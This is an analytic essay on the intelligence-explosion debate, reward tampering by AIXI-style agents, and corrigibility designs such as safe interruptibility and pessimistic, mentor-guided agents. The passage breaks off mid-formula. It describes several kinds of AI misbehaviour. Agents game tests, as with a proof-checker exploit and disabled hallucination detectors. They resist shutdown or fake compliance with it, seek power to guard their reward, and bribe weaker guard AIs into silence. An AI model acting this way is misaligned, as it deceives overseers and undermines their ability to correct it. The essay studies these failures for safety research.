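Schmidhuber looked for an explosion in the historical record. In 2003 he noticed that the intervals between breakthroughs in computing seemed to halve each time. Wilhelm Schickard built a mechanical calculator in 1623, and Charles Babbage conceived a programmable computer about two centuries later. Gödel, Turing and Konrad Zuse laid the foundations of modern computing a century after that, and the World Wide Web came another half-century later, in 1990. By this pattern, the next radical change was due by 2015, and the series would converge between 2030 and 2040.

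In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber extended the pattern to all of human history, counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He placed agriculture 128 lifetimes before 2040, writing 64, the beginnings of the Industrial Revolution 4, the first commercial computers and spacecraft 1, and personal computers and the Web one half. He allowed each date an error of about 10%.

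He then advised readers to take the list "with a grain of salt". He was born in 1963, wanted to witness the convergence, and couldn't expect to live long past 2040, so he might have picked the events that suited him. A historian in 1525 could have predicted a convergence in 1540 the same way, by assuming that the gaps between major events would keep halving. Western printing began around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed roughly 24 years after that.

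Schmidhuber suspected that such patterns come from the way people remember. If a society's history books give equal space to the last lifetime, the two before that, the four before those and so on, the great events they list will always seem to come faster towards the present. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar point about another list of milestones. Someone had told its author that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, but the author wondered whether anyone would have heard of either in a thousand years.

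Schmidhuber's warning about the historical pattern is more convincing than the pattern. One of his milestones at half a lifetime was a mathematical theory of universal AI developed at his own institute, and he himself asked whether anyone would still count it in the future. This kind of history gives almost no evidence for an intelligence explosion and none against one, because the argument about machines designing machines doesn't depend on the dates of past inventions.

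### The case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but disputes that a long period of accelerating growth would then make them several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Even steady exponential growth might not be enough, since a thousandfold increase at 2% a year takes almost 350 years.

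Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and that its defenders haven't supplied it. Chalmers had argued that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing much, though the difference in their intelligence was fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it shows nothing about the thousandth improvement.

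Fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Thorstad cites newer forecasts that it will level off at around 11 billion.

His main reason to expect the same of AI is that good ideas get harder to find. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity roughly every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose enough to offset an eighteenfold fall in its productivity.

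In the four-year example, an eighteenfold increase over some 21 doublings means that each doubling takes about 14% more work than the one before. If software researchers get twice as much done every time their computers double in speed, the extra work moves the infinite point from 4 years to about 4.7. Diminishing returns on that scale hardly matter, so long as research consists entirely of thinking. Genewein and colleagues make the related reply that training more human scientists takes years, but a company could probably run eighteen times as many artificial ones within hours by reassigning computers from other tasks, or within weeks by installing new ones.

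But research also involves experiments and factories, and here Thorstad's argument is stronger. If nine tenths of a process can speed up without limit and one tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Suppose that, in the same example, a tenth of the original two years goes on building equipment and waiting for results. No doubling can then take less than about ten weeks, so computer speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But computers would still get around 32 times faster every year until they hit some physical limit. One such bottleneck is therefore enough to prevent a singularity in the mathematical sense, though it may not prevent what most people would call an explosion.

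Thorstad also argues that intelligence lags behind computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought roughly linear improvement. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This is a fair objection to equating computing power with intelligence. But the choice of scale matters here too. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much against them.

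Thorstad has a good case against growth that stays explosive through many orders of magnitude, especially against forecasts that reach infinity on a given date. His case against a more modest explosion is weaker. Solomonoff thought society would already struggle to absorb a hundredfold increase in scientific work, and none of Thorstad's objections shows that growth would stop before reaching that level.

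### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues start with effective compute, the amount of computing available after allowing for better algorithms. This is easier to measure than an intelligence explosion, and they don't try to settle whether one will happen. Each year, better hardware increases computing per dollar by a factor of about 1.5, spending grows by a factor of about 2.5, and the computation needed for a given result falls to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow ten-billionfold in a decade.

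They call the estimate conservative and stress that the uncertainties in the factors also multiply. Replacing the threefold gain from algorithms with a more recent estimate of sixfold would double the total rate. Even without rising investment, the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall about fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

More computing isn't automatically more intelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four ways from AGI to superintelligence, any of which could happen alongside the others:

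- **Scaling.** Developers train larger models on more data and give them more time to think. Past gains have been fairly predictable, but nobody knows how long they will last.
- **New methods.** Researchers change the current approach in some basic way, for example to make learning much more efficient. This is the hardest to forecast.
- **Collectives.** Many human-level systems work together as companies or markets do. A chief executive that could talk to every employee at once would need far less bureaucracy.
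- **Recursive improvement.** AI does AI research, and the results make it better at doing more.

Collectives of AI systems could matter even if no single system became a genius. But human organisations outperform individuals partly by dividing work among specialists, and it is unclear how much a million copies of one model would gain from doing the same.

The Gödel machine improves itself by rewriting its code, but recursive improvement can take other forms. Genewein and colleagues compare three mechanisms for it with the ways humans became more capable. Better code and chips are like genetic evolution. Better data, tools and proofs, which later systems can use or train on, are like culture. Specialisation is like the division of labour, which let Einstein work on physics instead of farming.

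The table lists the obstacles they consider most important, and what might overcome them.

| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run short of good material for training | Simulations, practice and data made by AI |
| Money and resources | Spending, chips or energy can't keep growing | Profits from AI, greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | The current approach stops short of AGI | Extensions or new methods |
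| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | AI trained on human ideas can't form new concepts | Learning from direct contact with the world, collectives |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test superhuman systems quickly and reliably | Tests created and supervised by AI |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to regulation | Commercial and military competition |

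The last entry in the right-hand column could be bad news, because a government may drop a safety limit it had imposed in response to a rival's progress.

Abstraction is the most speculative of the seven obstacles. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on as much text as today, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. That may be right, but only an experiment could settle it, and a person with only those books would probably fail too. If the obstacle is real, AI would have to develop new concepts by testing them against the physical world, and the speed of experiments would limit progress.

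### AI doing AI research

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. It writes research code, tunes other models, helps design chips and produces training data. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to propose programs and keeps the ones that test well. It has found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks perform constantly, and improvements to the circuits of chips in production. Other systems have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch. Results like these make it difficult to disagree with Genewein and colleagues, who consider it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress.

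In an intelligence explosion, though, each gain has to shorten the wait for the next. Individual successes can't show that, but a lasting rise in the rate at which algorithms become more efficient would be better evidence. The newer sixfold estimate is double the older one, but it comes from different tasks and a shorter period, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI systems doing research. Genewein and colleagues want people to track how much of AI research is automated and how much that speeds up progress, and to look for regularities that would show early where progress will level off.

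They also regard evaluation as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement. They describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents quickly adopted the trick for problems they hadn't solved. Some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. If the checker's verdicts had been used to train the next generation of researchers, the agents would have become better at exploiting the bug, while their scores made them appear to be getting better at mathematics.

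## Reward maximisers that take control of their reward

AIXI has the same incentive as the agents that exploited the proof checker. It maximises the reward signal it receives rather than the outcome its designers wanted, so it will interfere with the signal if that brings more total reward than doing the job. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments on electrical self-stimulation of the brain.

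### Two hypotheses that fit the same past

Suppose an agent runs a recycling plant. A scale weighs the glass that the plant sorts each day and sends the agent a number between 0 and 1, which is its reward. A day of sorting without tampering with the scale earns 0.6. After 1,000 days, every reward so far fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the amount of glass sorted and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the scale sends.

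The scale has always been accurate, so both hypotheses predicted all 1,000 rewards, and Bayesian updating has not changed their relative weights. If the shortest program for the sensor hypothesis is three bits longer than the one for the task hypothesis, the odds are still 8 to 1 in favour of the task hypothesis, and they will be the same after another thousand days of honest work.

The agent can find out whether its reward follows the sensor or the task only on a day when the scale's reading doesn't match the amount of glass sorted. It could create such a day by doing no work and leaving a brick on the scale, which earns 1 if reward follows the sensor and nothing if it follows the task. If the trick works, the agent can repeat it every day, and if it fails, the agent has lost 0.6 and goes back to sorting glass. Trying it has a higher expected total reward than honest work whenever more than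 12 days remain. The trick will work, because the reward is in fact the number from the scale.

The agent would learn the same lesson from a faulty scale, without any tampering. Good behaviour during training also offers little reassurance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that an AI with no chance to tamper during training may reason about tampering later and come to see its past rewards as the output of a mechanism it could control, such as the human who gives fish to a bear.

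### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked whether only reward maximisers have this problem. They gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. The box initially passes everything through unaltered, but at each step the agent can write a program for it that changes what the agent observes. They compared four agents, which differ mainly in what they maximise.

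| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it observes | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal quickly, judged by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | The share of hypotheses it has ruled out | Does not keep using it |

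The agents don't need to be certain that the box exists. If the reward-seeker expects an average reward of 0.5 without using the box, it will use the box once it is more than two-thirds sure that it exists, even assuming that honest behaviour would earn a perfect 1 in a world without one. The goal-seeker can act on a much lower probability. If it could fake success in three steps but would need ten to achieve it, a probability of 1 in 128 is enough.

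The knowledge-seeker has no use for faked observations because it already knows what they will be, so they can't help it distinguish between hypotheses about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for AGI. That seems a strange recommendation, because although the agent doesn't deceive itself, it has no interest in human welfare and would take a city apart if the results were informative enough. The 2011 version could also watch coin tosses forever, since each toss rules out about half of the deterministic programs that fit its observations so far. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter fixed this flaw in 2013 with a version that does not treat noise as information.

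Ring and Orseau argued for most of these claims rather than proving them, and their case for the knowledge-seeker strictly speaking covers only a version that already knows its environment. They noted that the Gödel machine's design would not stop an agent from using the delusion box.

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case where the only alternative to the agent's present program is a "simpleton" that always gets zero, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own code. Because the box gives it a reward of 1 at every step, it can gain more only by surviving for more steps. The goal-seeker may first look for a safe place to use the box, which could involve hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

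### From a tampered sensor to a catastrophe

In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that an advanced enough agent's tampering with its reward would probably end in disaster. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. He imagines a magic box that displays a number showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as reward. He assumes the number is correct, so nobody has chosen a bad goal, but the agent can still put a piece of paper in front of the camera. Cohen therefore dislikes the common term "specification gaming", which suggests that choosing the reward more carefully would solve the problem.

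The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so looks for information that is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
4. It can test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its range of actions is rich enough to make taking over the world possible.
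6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win.

The first four imply that the agent will run something like the brick experiment and learn that reward follows the sensor. To keep the reward at its maximum, it then has to stop anyone from removing the brick. After that, it has smaller risks to guard against, such as comets. If more energy and equipment would raise its chance of keeping the reward from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, the agent has a reason to take them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that people lose, leaving none for growing food.

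Critics dispute that trained systems think about reward at all. The interviewer put to Cohen an objection, associated with the researcher Alex Turner, that training selects behaviour much as a breeder selects the best dog in a litter, and the dog need never know there was a contest. Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only by treating something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can tamper with anything it observes. This is a good reply for agents that must discover their goals while operating. It is weaker for a system that stops receiving rewards when its training ends, though Cohen expects such systems to be less useful.

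Humans also look like a counterexample, since evolution selected them for leaving descendants but few people pursue that aim directly. Cohen attributes this to evolution's slowness. Evolution can act only on lives that people actually live, and it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program can test a policy on imagined situations.

Cohen himself provides the best objection to the rational planning assumption, because he has designed an agent that violates it. He replies that this took deliberate effort, and that ordinary progress in the field will probably produce good planners. The assumption is therefore a forecast of what companies will choose to build.

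The assumption about bias fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet called Earth, where a computer is simulating chess". In the recycling plant, if the sensor hypothesis were 40 bits longer instead of three, trying the brick would be worthwhile only if more than about 4.5 billion years remained. Cohen answers that an agent doing broad real-world work has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the sensor hypothesis needs few extra bits. If the designers showed the agent examples of tampering and pressed a button to signal that these rewards don't count, it could still adopt the hypothesis "reward follows the sensor unless someone presses the button", which fits just as well. Cohen would still like researchers to find out whether enough complications of this sort could make the sensor hypothesis too unwieldy to consider.

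An agent with little time left has to give up a lot to run an experiment. The agent in the recycling plant never tries the brick if it has 12 days or fewer left. Cohen accepts this and says that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave dangerously. But he thinks an agent that plans over years will usually be able to find tests that require little sacrifice, if it is clever enough.

Even an agent that could edit the memory cell storing its reward would gain from taking over the world, because people would otherwise notice that the plant had stopped working and switch the agent off. The fifth assumption is more open to the objection that several machines of similar ability might keep one another in check. Cohen expects them to cooperate instead, because one comet defence system could protect the rewards of two agents as easily as one. If people use weaker machines as guards, a stronger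 machine could offer the guards maximum reward forever for staying quiet. That offer works only on guards that are themselves long-term reward maximisers, so this reply assumes that designers made the same mistake when they built the guards.

The last assumption is almost true by definition. In practice, large groups of capable people have tried to conquer the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is very hard. He also thinks a moderately advanced agent would find visible tampering a poor strategy, because people would shut it down. The argument therefore predicts that an agent will not find open tampering worthwhile until it is strong enough to get away with it, not that accidents will gradually get worse.

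### Hutter's changing answers

Hutter had been less worried about wireheading ten years earlier, though he had other worries. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that his 2005 book already discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), his reply to Chalmers, he listed guesses about how AIXI would behave.

| Would AIXI… | Hutter's guess | His reason |
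|---|---|---|
| trust a teacher? | Likely yes | None given |
| take drugs, meaning hack its reward? | Likely no | Death would make long-term reward small |
| copy itself? | Likely yes | If it believes copies help its goals |
| kill itself? | Likely yes if raised to believe in heaven, no if in hell | Maximum or minimum reward forever |
| improve itself (for weaker versions of AIXI)? | Likely yes | It raises reward |
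| manipulate or threaten teachers? | Likely yes | It may bring more reward |

Hutter left open whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths, killers or friendly. In his survey of universal AI from the same year, he repeated the guess about drugs but added a "but see" reference to Ring and Orseau. Others had already disagreed with him. According to *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, Yudkowsky argued before Ring and Orseau that AIXI could find ways to control its reward channel.

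The guess about drugs depends on the comparison with humans. Drugs damage the body that takes them, so an agent that values future reward should refuse them. But the reward-seeker with a delusion box can still reason and receive information about the world, so valuing long-term reward gives it a reason to use the box. Hutter already expected AIXI to control its reward by threatening a teacher, so it is hard to see why AIXI would refuse the box unless the box was likely to kill the agent.

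In his later work, Hutter takes the danger more seriously. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter reviewed the arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including over people, to intervene in its own reward. They proposed a less ambitious variant. In a 2024 keynote on the safety of superintelligence, Hutter listed wireheading as a real failure and compared it to people taking drugs to feel happy. According to one listener, he also invited doctoral students to prove or disprove the conjecture that an agent would keep protecting itself and gathering resources even after wireheading.

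Ring and Orseau's survival result supports the conjecture in their simplified case. Suppose a wireheaded agent gets a reward of 1 a day and faces a 1% risk each day of being unplugged. It can expect about 100 days of reward, or about 1,000 if guarding its power supply cuts the daily risk to 0.1%.

The opposite conjecture is that the agent would reduce itself to a simple loop that triggers the reward and do nothing else. This would be a relief, but a far-sighted agent would have to give up its defences to become such a loop. The conjecture seems more plausible for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, or one whose tampering accidentally destroys its ability to plan.

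### Changing what the agent maximises

Tom Everitt, one of Hutter's doctoral students in Canberra, studied which parts of an agent's design give it an incentive to tamper with its reward. In 2016 he and his co-authors concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, presents a similar design principle called "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function).

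Suppose the agent in the recycling plant could rewrite the program that turns readings from the scale into rewards, so that it always gave a reward of 1. An ordinary reward maximiser would make the change, because it counts the rewards that the new program would give. An agent built on Everitt's principle uses the present program to evaluate the resulting future. That program would give very little reward if the plant stopped sorting glass, so the agent would leave it alone.

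The agent may still use the brick, because its present program treats the scale's reading as correct. Everitt's work treats tampering with the inputs to the reward function as a separate problem that needs its own solution. Another drawback of the principle is that the agent, like the Gödel machine, may resist a correction its designers want to make.

In 2017, Everitt, Orseau, Hutter, Legg and Victoria Krakovna studied agents whose observed reward sometimes differs from the true one. They found that ordinary learning methods do badly even when designed to allow for the errors. Extra sources of information can help, such as an inspector who looks at the glass instead of the scale. Some randomness can also help. If 1,000 plans score well enough and ten involve tampering, an agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will probably choose one of the ten, while an agent that picks at random from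 the 1,000 will do so 1% of the time.

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Bill Hibbard tried to stop agents from tampering with their inputs by defining utility over the environment's hidden state, as represented in the agent's model of the world. The agent infers this state from its actions as well as its observations, so one that remembers putting a brick on the scale has no reason to infer that the plant has sorted more glass. In an unpredictable world, it also has a reason to keep its senses accurate, since it needs them to estimate the true state.

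A learned model won't identify which part of it represents the glass, let alone human welfare. Hibbard proposed asking people simulated from the agent's model to rate possible futures. But an agent rewarded for future people's satisfaction could change the people, which is wireheading with humans as the sensor. He therefore had the agent judge the future by the values people hold now. Even if that works, the agent can't adapt if people later change their minds.

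Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) extended AIXI to goals other than reward. They cite the 2022 argument that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward the creators chose. Their agent can maximise any continuous utility function of its whole history of actions and perceptions, and they prove that an optimal policy exists.

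The main difficulty is that some programs in AIXI's mixture predict the start of a history and then produce nothing more, and no algorithm can remove them all. If the end of the output is taken to mean death, the designers must decide how to value a life that ends at that point. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a perilous one gives 2, but the perilous one has a 50% chance each time of ending everything before the reward arrives. Each round counts half as much as the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 in total, compared with two thirds for always choosing the perilous one.

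The lack of a prediction could also mean that the hypothesis leaves open what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter handle this case with a cautious kind of average from the theory of imprecise probability. For ordinary rewards, it gives the same value as the standard AIXI calculation, because the worst possible continuation, like death, adds no further reward. For other goals, the two readings can lead to different choices.

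This gives designers more freedom but doesn't protect them by itself. If they choose a utility function that depends only on observations, they get Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which uses the delusion box. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that any safety application would come much later and that he doesn't imagine a safe but useful function is easy to write down.

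### Gamed tests in 2025 and 2026

Real systems have raised their scores by faking success, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did in 2025 with its hallucination markers and the mathematics agents did in 2026 with the proof checker. Both cases fit the theory's most basic prediction, that a system under pressure to raise a score will find ways to raise it without doing the job. The prediction is not very specific, though, since students and companies do the same.

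In the theory, AIXI tampers with its reward because it has worked out where the reward comes from and calculated that tampering will increase it, and it could succeed at the first attempt. The Darwin machine favours changes that score well, so a change that disables a detector can spread even if no part of the system represents where scores come from. Like the agent with the accurate scale, anyone who sees only the higher score cannot tell which explanation is correct, because both predict it.

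The mathematics agents do not look much like pure reward maximisers, because some of them protested against the cheating, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its score. Training may instead produce a mixture of aims, some of them unrelated to reward. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that AGIs trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people for higher reward, and could also acquire other goals that conflict with human interests. Theorems about AIXI are mainly relevant to the first possibility.

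Stronger evidence for Cohen's argument would be a system that hid its tampering, resisted a repair to the test, or spent resources guarding a score that was already at its maximum. Guarding the score would be the strongest evidence of the three, because a system that merely repeats a trick that worked before has no reason to defend it.

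## Agents that accept shutdown, defer to a mentor or limit their ambitions

If a reward maximiser tends to guard its reward, designers can try to build an agent that has no reason to. By 2018 this had become a major interest of Hutter's group in Canberra. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, surveyed the field and gave two reasons for studying machines that nobody had built. One was precaution, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is unlikely. The other was that controlling something more intelligent than oneself is an interesting problem in itself. They also connected the Legg–Hutter score to danger, because if two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in the same environment, the higher-scoring one will typically get its way.

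The reviewers compared the research agendas of several institutions, including their own in Canberra, which covered corrupted rewards and data, self-modification, decision theory, and corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Some researchers adjust the reward so that the agent gains nothing by preventing a shutdown, and others build agents that act as if they will never be shut down. A third approach makes the agent unsure what its reward is, so that it takes a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. Such an agent may ignore the command if it thinks the person is mistaken, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault.

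In his 2024 keynote, Hutter presented several of his group's designs, including agents that would rather shut down than become too powerful, agents that assume the worst and ask a mentor, and agents with no goals outside a sealed room. Theorems support each design, but their conditions would be hard to meet in practice.

### Death as missing probability

Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next perception can add up to less than 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, the agent assigns a 2% chance to perceiving nothing more and never acting again. Steps that never happen add no reward, so the design implicitly gives death a value of exactly zero.

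Whether zero is attractive depends on the other rewards. If the agent expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.3 each, the total is 3, so it prefers to live. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, each step brings −0.7 and the total is −7, so the agent prefers to die. Subtracting a constant normally doesn't change an agent's choices, because every plan loses the same amount, but here a plan that ends early loses less. Martin and colleagues proved both cases for an agent that already knows its environment. With non-negative rewards, it avoids any action certain to kill it at once, as long as it has something better to do. With negative rewards, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

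They suggested using this as a built-in limit on capable machines. A weak machine with negative rewards would do its job as well as it could, because it couldn't find a way to end its existence. A machine intelligent enough to find a way would destroy itself instead of improving itself further. Other proposed tripwires shut a machine down when it breaks a stated rule, which a clever machine might get around, but this one doesn't rely on such a rule.

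Martin and colleagues admit that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to die is a significant design problem. Such an agent might provoke its operators into destroying it, or try to make sure that nobody could ever restart it. The maximum reward also has to be below zero, because otherwise an agent that can tamper with its reward could set it to 0 forever, which would make living as good as dying. Anyone who wanted a more powerful machine could remove the limit by adding 1 to every reward.

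AIXI also misjudges its own risk of death, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk, and AIXI starts with equal weights on a hypothesis that includes this risk and one that doesn't. After surviving 100 steps, it favours the no-risk hypothesis by 2.7 to 1, and after 1,000 steps by about 23,000 to 1. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows falls to zero, whatever the true risk is. It may still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, provided it has never jumped. An agent with positive rewards could therefore become careless about the dangers it has survived by luck.

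### Interruptions that leave no lesson

A less drastic aim is a machine that doesn't interfere with its off switch. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong gave the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside now averages only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody meant to change its task. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

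Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in its world. The operator's signal makes the robot follow a different policy, such as standing still, and the robot learns from the experience as if it had chosen to stand still. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it ends up acting as though it will never be interrupted again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies this idea to systems of several agents.

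Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action from the reward it brings plus the value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes. Suppose the robot has gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1, but half the time an interruption makes it stand still, which is worth 0. Q-learning still values going outside at 1, because carrying a box is the best next action. Sarsa's estimate averages 0.5, so the robot stays indoors.

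Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They also proved that the same is possible for an ideal agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. This is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. But an agent that plans perfectly around its interruptions is not safely interruptible. If interruptions are frequent enough, it will choose an uninterrupted task with a reward of 0.9 over an interrupted one with a reward of 1.

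The proof for Q-learning requires the button to fail sometimes, because an agent that always stops at the same point may never learn what lies beyond it. The button becomes fully reliable only in the limit. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, as many as 7% of presses could still have no effect after a million steps. Designers can choose a lower failure rate, but the agent then explores more slowly. The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which are one of the main reasons to have an off switch.

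*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a small computer game. The agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses a point per step. A tile on the way has a 50% chance of holding the agent in place until the game ends at step 100. A button off the direct route disables the tile. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour adds 5, an agent that ignores the button averages −30 points and one that presses it earns 35. The designers want the agent to ignore the button, but an agent that maximises points will press it.

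Leike and colleagues, including Legg and Orseau, tested two deep-learning agents on this game and others like it. With some tuning, both agents became quite good at collecting visible reward, but they did badly on a hidden measure of safe behaviour. The researchers had expected this, since neither agent had any mechanism for handling such problems. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee for Q-learning depends on how engineers build the switch. It wouldn't have helped here, because the tile blocks the agent's movement instead of overriding its choice of action.

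An agent that ignores its shutdown button may still learn how people react to it. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe a related agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It has no reason to use resources to protect or disable the button. But if it learns that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap the machine if it didn't, it has a reason to pretend to shut down when they press it. Pretending reduces its reward, so the agent may then try to persuade the operators not to press the button, or seek enough power that it no longer has to take them into account.

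### Assuming the worst

AIXI averages over its hypotheses, so a likely gain can outweigh an unlikely disaster. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that considers the worst case instead. It collects hypotheses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those hypotheses. Suppose the agent can use either a familiar method or a new one, and has three hypotheses about the results.

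| Hypothesis | Probability | Reward from new method | Reward from familiar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method works | 90% | 1 | 0.6 |
| New method fails | 8% | 0 | 0.6 |
| Both methods fail | 2% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the hypotheses prefers the new method, from which it expects to earn 0.90, to the familiar one, from which it expects 0.59. With the share set at 95%, the pessimistic agent considers the top two hypotheses and chooses the familiar method, which earns 0.6 under both. At 99% it has to consider all three, and neither method is sure to earn anything, so it hands the decision to its mentor, a person or a policy that the designers trust.

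The agent also asks for help when the mentor might do much better. It picks one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst case by a random margin, it asks. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a coin, and heads earns twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

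Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that hasn't happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event, or even be able to recognise it. The proof uses a hypothesis that makes the same predictions as the truth until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two. An agent that considers enough hypotheses will always include this one, and will therefore avoid the event or let the mentor decide.

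But "enough" can be an enormous number. If the warning starts with a weight of one in a billion, the theorem guarantees a failure rate below 1% only when the share is at least 99.999999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first. As false hypotheses dropped out, the true one would gain weight, and so would the warning. But the agent's hypotheses must still include the true environment, and no finite limit is known on how long the agent takes to match the mentor.

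Pessimism may also discourage wireheading. In the recycling plant, leaving a brick on the scale earns nothing if reward depends on the glass rather than the scale's reading, so a pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses has no reason to try it. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument, and advise readers to demand more rigour from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

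### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get similar caution from an agent that maximises expected reward in the ordinary way. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses include rewards as low as −*L*, a large negative number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new.

A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If *L* is 999, a mentor always takes over when the agent estimates at least a 1 in 500 chance that every future reward will be −999. A mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from what the mentor does.

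The expected number of steps on which the safety trigger fires is at most

```
L / (1 − γ)  ×  ln(1 / w)
```

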